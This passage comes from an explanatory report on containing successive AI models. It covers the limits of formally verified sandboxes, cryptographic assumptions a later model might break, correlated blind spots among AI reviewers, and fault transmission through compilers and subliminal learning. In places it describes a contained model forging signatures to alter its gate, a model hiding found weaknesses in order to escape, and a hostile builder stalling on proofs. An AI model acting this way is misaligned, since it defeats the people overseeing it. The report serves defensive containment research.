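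The list does not include the AI model, its training or its instructions. The proof does not cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney want companies to keep an ordinary sandbox underneath. Verified systems do sometimes fail because an assumption about components like these was wrong.

### Whether the guarantee survives a stronger model

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee does not weaken as the contained model becomes more capable. They are right within the boundary they describe, because the interface fixes the set of possible actions and the proof covers every choice from that set. A stronger model can choose more cleverly, but neither the builder's successor nor any later model can violate the proved property within the boundary. If the builder had only searched for flaws, the successor's chance of escaping would depend on how good it was at finding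 flaws the builder missed.

This could help the chain of handoffs a great deal. The company would not have to argue again, for each new model, that the verified part of its containment will hold it. It also matters less that the builder is the weaker model. If the builder cannot find a proof, the checker rejects its attempts and the engineers know they have no proof. But when a builder searches for flaws and finds none, the engineers cannot tell whether it missed any.

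People also don't need to trust a builder as much when it writes proofs as when it does its other jobs, as long as they control the specification. A hostile builder could refuse to try, or claim that it can't find a proof, but that would only delay the company, not weaken its security.

Outside the boundary, the contained model's ability matters as much as ever. Moon and Varshney argue that mismatches between the specification and the real system are an engineering problem that people can track down and fix, and that more capable models do not make it worse. This is only partly right, because although a stronger model does not create new mismatches, it is more likely to find existing ones.

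The guarantee also depends on how much the interface allows. If the agent is permitted to run any command on a computer, proving that it takes only permitted actions guarantees very little. Many of the agents that companies use today, including Claude Code and the agents that broke into Hugging Face, work by running commands. To contain them, engineers would have to prove that a lower layer, such as the kernel or the hypervisor, limits what a command can do. The proofs for seL4 show that this is possible for a small kernel. But most companies run their agents on Linux, which is thousands of times larger than seL4, and the published AI-written proofs cover only parts of it. For example, Claude has proved that Linux's implementation of one compression format follows the format's standard.

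Companies will also want to give stronger models more to do. A model that only reads files may later need to change them, send email or install software, and each new action needs a rule and a new proof. The seL4 team once spent a person-year on a single change, but proof now takes much less work with AI, so it need not put a company off. Somebody still has to decide what each new rule should be.

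## What does a machine-checked proof leave unproved?

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from a set of assumptions. It does not show that the statement covers everything the engineers care about, or that the assumptions are true of the machines they use.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a program that runs on several machines and has to behave as if it ran on one. The team found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers, and others made the system return incorrect results.

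Verification worked better than these bugs suggest. According to the paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, the bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to everything else. The researchers also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, and found none.

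### A specification that leaves something out

A specification can guarantee too little. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the 2017 paper, mentions the question of whether a system is guaranteed to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again. Without that guarantee, the system might pay twice and still meet its specification.

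The same thing can happen with proofs written by AI. By April 2026, ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a new version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This only covers files that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker would send a file made in some other way, and a decompressor could crash on every such file without violating the theorem.

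Anthropic's faulty network filter was a similar case in containment. A proof that it released data only to approved addresses would have been correct but would not have protected the users' files.

### Unverified code around the verified part

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on varied inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed.

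It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which the agents had proved nothing. This code used the size written in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous size written in it could crash the program. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, and it affected every version of Lean up to that time.

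The bug in the archive reader is more worrying for containment. Code that reads incoming files or messages is the first code an attacker reaches, and it is often messy, so engineers may be tempted to leave it out of the proof. Even the PocketFlow proof relies on a small piece of unverified code to interpret the model's output.

### Hardware that departs from its description

A proof about a program also depends on a description of the processor that runs it. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in widely used processors. To save time, these processors started instructions before checking whether they were needed or allowed. If they were not, the processors discarded the results but left traces in their caches, which a program could use to recover data it had no permission to read.

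Suppose engineers had proved that a kernel never lets one program read another's memory, using a description of the processor that left out these traces. The proof would be valid for the processor they described, but not for the real one. They could add the traces to the description only after learning about them. This is one argument for Guillotine's separate processor cores, which remove one kind of sharing altogether, so engineers do not have to describe all its effects.

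### Errors in compilers and proof checkers

Engineers often write and verify a program in one language, then use a compiler to translate it into instructions for the processor. If the compiler translates it incorrectly, the processor runs a different program from the one they verified.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

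The compiler CompCert, much of which its developers had formally verified, did far better. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as saying that the "middle end" bugs they found in every other compiler were absent from CompCert. The middle end is the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster. The bugs they found in CompCert were in unverified parts. Proofs about compiled code, like Claude's for the 123 open-source libraries, avoid the problem of compiler bugs and would also help against a compiler altered on purpose.

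Proof checkers can be wrong too, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

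The next bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for turning one whole number into another. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A slightly old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, adds that a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the kernel's approach there. This time an attacker could also get past comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July and released it after a colleague reviewed it.

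In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed Lean accepting a very short, meaningless proof of a theorem whose real proof is enormous. Lean accepted it because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string. The firm found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These bugs are a fairly small problem for containment. To pass both the kernel and nanoda, a false proof needed a separate bug in each, and Breitner now counts 36 checkers in a public collection that Lean's developers set up. Engineers can also recheck old proofs after fixing a checker to learn whether any depended on the bug.

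### People and procedures

The Collatz case was partly a failure to keep software updated. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug when Kumar published the file, so anyone with the latest version would have seen it reject the proof. People a week behind on updates had two checkers that both accepted it.

A proof about a container also assumes that people install and connect it as the proof describes. A proof about the sandbox's code would not have revealed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, nor would it have made OpenAI's staff stop their test in June.

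### How much of the world can a proof describe?

A machine-checked proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as well as those symbols describe it. A critical essay made this point in 2024, when researchers were arguing online about how far formal verification can protect people from AI. Many of the dangers people fear most from AI involve living things and whole societies, which are too complicated to model precisely. Even with a good model, people might not be able to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict what would happen.

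Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about provable safety with Tegmark, replied with a narrower aim. Omohundro wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, and listed four requirements:

- Software should have no security holes.
- Cryptography should withstand mathematical attacks.
- Hardware should not leak signals to an adversary's sensors.
- Social mechanisms should not be open to manipulation.

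Omohundro thought the only practical way to be sure of all this was to model the systems formally and prove that a specified class of adversaries could not break specified rules. He expected AI to make this work fast and cheap, and wanted untrusted AI systems to supply designs with proofs that trusted systems could check.

Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, so protecting ours would be a partial solution at best. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The full plan required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that happened would be the most dangerous.

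Omohundro has the stronger argument on containment software. People design the sandbox, and its rules concern files, messages and memory, which they can define exactly. They do not need a model of biology to prove that a program releases messages only to approved addresses. The objection about hidden infrastructure concerns AI systems that are already free, so it shows a limit to what containment can do for the world but does not show that a container would fail.

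The critics are right about the physical and human parts of containment. Engineers cannot prove that a chip matches its description, and no one has a precise model of how an administrator responds to a persuasive message. The objection about starting conditions also applies in a simpler form, because someone has to check that the real machine is set up as the proof assumes. That is much easier than measuring the weather or a living cell, but people still get it wrong, as they did in the incidents of 2026.

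Cryptography is the exception on Omohundro's list. Its security usually depends on an assumption nobody has proved, even though it is pure mathematics and so looks ideal for proof.

### Problems that people assume are hard

Suppose the gate from the earlier example accepts a change to its address list only if the change carries the company's digital signature, which only someone with a secret key should be able to produce. Engineers can prove that the gate rejects every change without a valid signature. But to conclude that the contained model cannot change the list, they also have to know that the model cannot forge a signature.

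Cryptographers usually argue that a signature scheme is secure in two steps. They first prove that anyone who could forge signatures quickly could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly, and then assume that nobody can solve that problem quickly. A computer can check the first step. The second rests mostly on experience, since people have tried to solve the problem for years and failed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

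HAWK had survived several such attempts. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as an experimental signature system, designed by an international team to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

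HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but they did not know whether anyone could. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack halves the effective length of the key. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and would then lose much of its appeal.

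No one was using HAWK to protect anything, and the attack does not affect other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. NIST holds these competitions partly to expose such weaknesses, and researchers had already broken other candidates, including SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK was new because it required so little human expertise. The researcher guiding Mythos Preview had studied theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

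In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems about "module lattices", the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current NIST standards that companies have begun to adopt. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, so older attacks still need far fewer operations.

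The new attack means that enlarging each structured part of the lattice would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by adding more parts of the same size instead. The group expects people to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It also mentions separate new attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are.

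In December, the US government and the two companies disclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, but did not name the affected systems. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who has worked on cryptography, told Paoletto that such warnings are quite rare.

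Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. Both companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

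### When a later model breaks an assumption

Suppose model N built the gate and proved that it rejects unsigned changes. People read the specification, several checkers accepted the proof, and the signature system had a good reputation. Model N+1 then finds a way to forge signatures. It can now add any address to the list, and the gate will accept the change while still satisfying everything model N proved about it.

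If signatures turned out to be easy to forge, the company wouldn't find out by running the proof through the checkers again. The checkers would still accept it, because the proof never included the claim that signatures are hard to forge. This makes a false assumption harder to notice than a bug in a checker.

Moon and Varshney's claim that their guarantee survives stronger models depends on the engineers' assumptions. A proof that the gate compares each address with its list holds against any later model, as long as the hardware works and nobody changes the list. A proof that only the company can change the list is weaker, because it depends on what the contained model can't work out.

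The 2026 findings give companies a reason to take this seriously. Anthropic says that in one year language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The December weaknesses also came from unreleased models, the kind a company would want to contain. However, none of the published attacks breaks a system in use, and a contained model might lack the computing power for a demanding attack even if it discovered one.

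Model N's opinion of an assumption may be unreliable. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude reported that "there's nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it to be more ambitious, Claude found a way to make the best attack on one weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. Full AES is still secure, but a company that had accepted Claude's first answer would have had too much confidence in the cipher.

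A company could ask model N+1 to attack the assumptions before relying on them, much as Anthropic and OpenAI test their unreleased models. This worked in December because the models reported at least some of what they found, but a model that wanted to escape might not report any. People would also need time to check the answers. Mythos Preview took a week to find its attack on the weakened AES, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

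Because Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the weak algorithms, other developers cannot tell whether their own containment depends on them. These developers can move to NIST's new standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI say are unaffected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends doing so, preferably alongside a system based on different mathematics. It also recommends designing software so that engineers can replace any one system quickly.

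If a container's gate accepts any replacement software with a valid signature, a model that can forge signatures can install its own before engineers install theirs. They could avoid this by requiring someone to update the gate by hand at the machine, which is slower but does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

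## Do successive models miss the same flaws?

A company that uses an AI model to build containment will want something else to check the work, such as another model, a set of tests or a person. The check is only useful if it catches flaws that the model missed. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of flaws get past both. If the second reviewer misses exactly the same flaws as the first, 5% get past both, and the company gains nothing from the second review.

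Engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, when some hoped to make software for aircraft and nuclear reactors more reliable by having several teams each write a version of the same program. The versions would run side by side and the system would use the majority result, so that the correct versions would override a faulty one.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

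Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same answer as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the answers differ. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and helped to correct. They concluded only that writing several versions may help less than people expect when they assume the versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

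### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen without any contact between the authors. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input, let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

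average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive, and separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. In one example, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a voting system would need 17 programs to reach a target that five would meet if they failed independently.

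The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose 90% of flaws are ordinary, and a model reviewing the code misses 1% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and it misses 41% of those, so it misses 5% overall. Two such models both miss about 1.7% of all flaws, almost all of them subtle. That is nearly seven times as many as they would both miss if their misses were independent.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. In the formula, the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. Because a covariance can be negative, programs developed by different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

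For instance, the second check might be a set of tests that misses 5.5% of the ordinary flaws but only 0.5% of the subtle ones. These tests are no better than the second reader overall, but they work much better in combination with the first reader.

| | Ordinary flaws (90%) | Subtle flaws (10%) | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader misses | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Two readers both miss | 0.01% | 16.8% | 1.7% |
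| The tests miss | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| One reader and the tests both miss | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.07% |

### The experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to generate 69 attempts at the program, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests.

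In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several of the coding tools.

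Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one of the three programs made, but not those that two shared. The shared mistakes were avoidable, since none of the programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed any tests.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

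Most of the evidence about language models comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
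| Same wrong answer, on average | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

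Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

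A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though it did not know whose answers it was checking. A builder model is therefore probably a poor choice to review its own work.

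These results may not fully apply to the search for flaws. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, so their figures measure how similar the wrong answers were, not how often both models were wrong. A reviewer who misses a flaw is also not choosing from a list of wrong answers. Multiple-choice tests can themselves create similarities between models' errors. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, but this pattern depended on one small model.

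More recent work suggests that some pairs of models are much less alike than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to compare the writing of 38 models. Such a program can shrink two texts further when they share patterns. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests. The pairs whose writing differed most still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the pairs whose writing was most alike. They have not yet tested whether choosing models whose writing differs makes a system more reliable.

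Two models can also make different errors on one kind of task and similar errors on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model on 62 tasks. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting events. A company therefore needs to compare reviewers on the kind of work they will do.

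### Shared misses in code

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested this on a small scale for code review. Four AI reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic's models, each examined five short programs five times. Each program contained a planted bug that broke an industry-specific rule, and the reviewers did not receive the rules.

All four reviewers missed, every time, a bug that broke a rule about which medical codes can describe a patient's main diagnosis. Another program had swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Only Google's Gemini caught this, and it did so every time. Claude's reviews stated in all five runs that the swapped figures were the official ones.

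Tests based on the rules caught all five bugs, though the person who wrote those tests knew where the bugs were. In an earlier trial with textbook programming mistakes, Claude found every bug on every attempt. The bugs that several reviewers missed were impossible to recognise from the code alone.

Containment code could easily have bugs like this. Whether a model should be able to contact a certain address depends on the company's plans and on what else the address makes possible. If nobody tells the reviewers about these, adding more reviewers may not help.

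The evidence on combining models for security work is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on repairing 56 flaws. Only two flaws were repaired by one model and no others, so combining the models would have helped little. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), however, reports that combining models made both detection and repair more reliable. We can infer little from either result about the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

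### From one version to the next

New versions of a model lose many of the old one's weaknesses but keep some. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searched for weaknesses in a series of OpenAI models. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, the average error rate fell from 75% to 29% and the number of distinct groups of failures fell from 16 to five, but some kinds of failure persisted.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly but with confidence. For a pair of DeepSeek models, the figure was 47%.

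The closest evidence about security flaws comes from the searches of Firefox. Claude Mythos Preview had better search tools than Claude Opus 4.6, but it found so many more flaws that it clearly did not miss all the flaws the older model missed.

A flaw in the containment survives review if the builder and the reviewer share the blind spot that caused it. The contained model will also miss the flaw if it has the same blind spot. The company is therefore in the most danger when the builder and reviewer are alike and the contained model is different. It would come close to this if one copy of model N built the containment for model N+1 and another copy reviewed it.

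A shared blind spot can also make a chain of models look safer than it is. If several models in a row missed the same flaw, the company would record several rounds without an escape, but a later model could still find the flaw. This can happen even if no model passes its faults to its successor through training, which is a separate danger.

Reviewing may also become harder after a handoff. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. Mistakes by more capable models showed fewer obvious signs of error, such as self-contradictions, and were harder for the checkers to catch. If model N+1 takes over as builder and model N reviews its work, model N will probably miss more mistakes than it would in a weaker model's work.

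### What a third reviewer adds

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a backup will help. It assumes that a share of failures, called β, has a common cause that makes every component fail at once. The remaining failures are independent. If each reviewer misses a share q of flaws, the share that all n reviewers miss is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 5% of flaws and that half of those misses have a common cause. The half is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this fraction for AI reviewers of containment code. Both reviewers would miss 2.5% of flaws through the common cause and about 0.06% (2.5% of 2.5%) by coincidence. The total is about 2.6%, roughly ten times the 0.25% that two independent reviewers would both miss. A third reviewer with the same common cause could reduce only the 0.06%, so adding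 it would barely help.

| Share of misses with a common cause | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| One tenth | 5% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| One half | 5% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, the contained model had a 92% chance of finding at least one flaw that the builder missed. An independent second reviewer would cut this to about 12%, and a third to less than 1%. If half of the misses had a common cause, the chance would be about 72% with either two or three reviewers.

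The beta-factor model is pessimistic because it assumes some flaws get past every reviewer. In the example with ordinary and subtle flaws, a third reader would cut the share of flaws missed from 1.7% to 0.7%, since each reader has some chance of noticing a subtle flaw. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) allows for both cases by giving each error its own chance of getting past a check. Repeated checks gradually catch most errors, but not those that are almost certain to get past each check.

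### Which differences help most

Using models from different developers is an easy remedy, and evidence suggests it helps somewhat. In the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by two to seven percentage points, so switching developers removes only a small part of the similarity. But a different developer's model sometimes finds what others miss, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did with Firefox.

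The company should not decide whether a flaw is real by a majority vote of the reviewers. If only one of three can detect a subtle flaw, the other two will outvote it. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when most programmers would get an input wrong, adding more programmers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI can replace human code review, recommends requiring several models to all approve a change. This gives each reviewer a veto, but engineers will have more false alarms to investigate.

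The case for using different methods is stronger, in theory and in practice. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026), some models read ordinary source code, while others received a diagram of the code's grammar or of the order in which its instructions can run. The models that read source code often caught flaws the others missed, but they also raised more false alarms. Proof and testing also catch different bugs. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries exposed bugs that tests had missed, and testing lean-zip exposed bugs its proofs did not cover.

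Two methods can still fail together if they start from the same mistake, such as an error in the specification. Sharing tests can cause a similar problem. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions more alike. For this reason, Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of 200 entry tests.

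Human reviewers differ from AI models more than the models usually differ from each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the typical correlation between two people's forecasting errors at 0.1 to 0.3, while the average among the three models it studied was 0.77. People and models also seem to miss different flaws, since each has found some in Firefox that the other had overlooked.

People's mistakes are not fully independent either, as the 27 students showed, and people cannot read millions of lines of code. They are probably most useful for checking the specification and the assumptions behind it. An engineer who knows what the company wants to protect may spot a mistake that no model could find in the code. People should also check evidence about the contained model's aims, since models that gather it may make the same mistakes.

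A company cannot fully confirm that its reviewers are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that when software has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. But the company can look for signs that its reviewers are too alike. It could plant flaws in a test copy of its containment, as DARPA did in its contest, and count how many both reviewers miss. The result might be too optimistic. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* warns that a reviewer can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones that a particular builder tends to make. The company should also test the reviewers on real flaws from the builder's earlier work.

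## Can a model pass its own faults to its successor?

A model transmits a fault to its successor when the successor, or its containment, has the fault because the earlier model had it. If engineers had repaired the earlier model in time, the later model and its containment would not have had the fault. Successive models can also share a blind spot just because people trained them in similar ways. In that case the fault was not transmitted, and repairing one model would do nothing for the other.

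AI companies use the same models for many jobs, and a model can pass its faults to its successor by writing tools that later models depend on, producing text that later models learn from, or grading other models' behaviour. The containment plan itself creates little risk of this, because model N builds a container for model N+1 and has no part in training it.

### A fault that appears in no source code

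The classic example is the compiler. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it translates and use the current version to compile the next, so each version builds its successor.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained what this can lead to, beginning with a harmless case. Suppose developers want their compiler to recognise a new symbol for a vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. They first have to write 11 in the compiler's source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with the symbol, because the new compiler already translates the symbol into 11. Every later version gets this translation from the version that compiled it, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source code.

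A deliberate fault can persist in the same way. Someone can tamper with a compiler so that it adds a flaw to certain programs and to new versions of itself, then restore the compiler's original source code. Developers could then read every line of that code and find nothing wrong.

Thompson tried this attack on an experimental victim. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim never noticed, even after examining the machine code, because the compiler had also corrupted the tool used to examine it. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than trusting any statement that it is clean. If a model wrote the software, the company still has to judge whether to trust the model.

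### Checking a compiler with an unrelated one

David Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a defence where security specialists had for years thought there was none. Suppose engineers suspect compiler A, which its developers compiled from its own source code. They need that source code and an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They use B to compile A's source code. This gives them a new compiler that should behave as the source code says, although its machine code differs from A's because B translates differently.
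2. They use the new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. They compare the result with the original A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden fault, the two should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source code. If A has a hidden fault that it passes to its successors, the two will differ.

The test works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result and B does not carry the same hidden fault. B can be a poor compiler and can even carry other hidden faults. A match shows only that A behaves as its source code specifies, so someone still has to read the source code for faults.

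A company could use this test on any compiler that a builder model has modified. It would need a second compiler that the model has not changed, which is easy to find today but may become harder to find as AI models write more software.

The test does not work on the models themselves. No source code specifies exactly what a trained model should do, and retraining a model with different tools would produce a different model even if nobody had tampered with either.

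### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Models can also pass traits to other models through training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often says owls.

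Researchers have used seemingly unrelated data to transmit malicious behaviour, flattery and a habit of answering in a particular language, as well as animal preferences.

In the original study, the teacher and student had to start from the same model. A preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for example. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the two start with the same parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. On any given input, the teacher's output shifts by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. A training step that pulls the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's parameters in the direction *JᵀJd*. The overlap between this change and the teacher's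 is:

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. The argument does not apply to a student that starts with different parameters, because its *J* is different. The argument also assumes that training has changed the teacher only slightly. The owl-loving teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than from training, so the argument explains that experiment only by analogy.

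### How robust is the effect?

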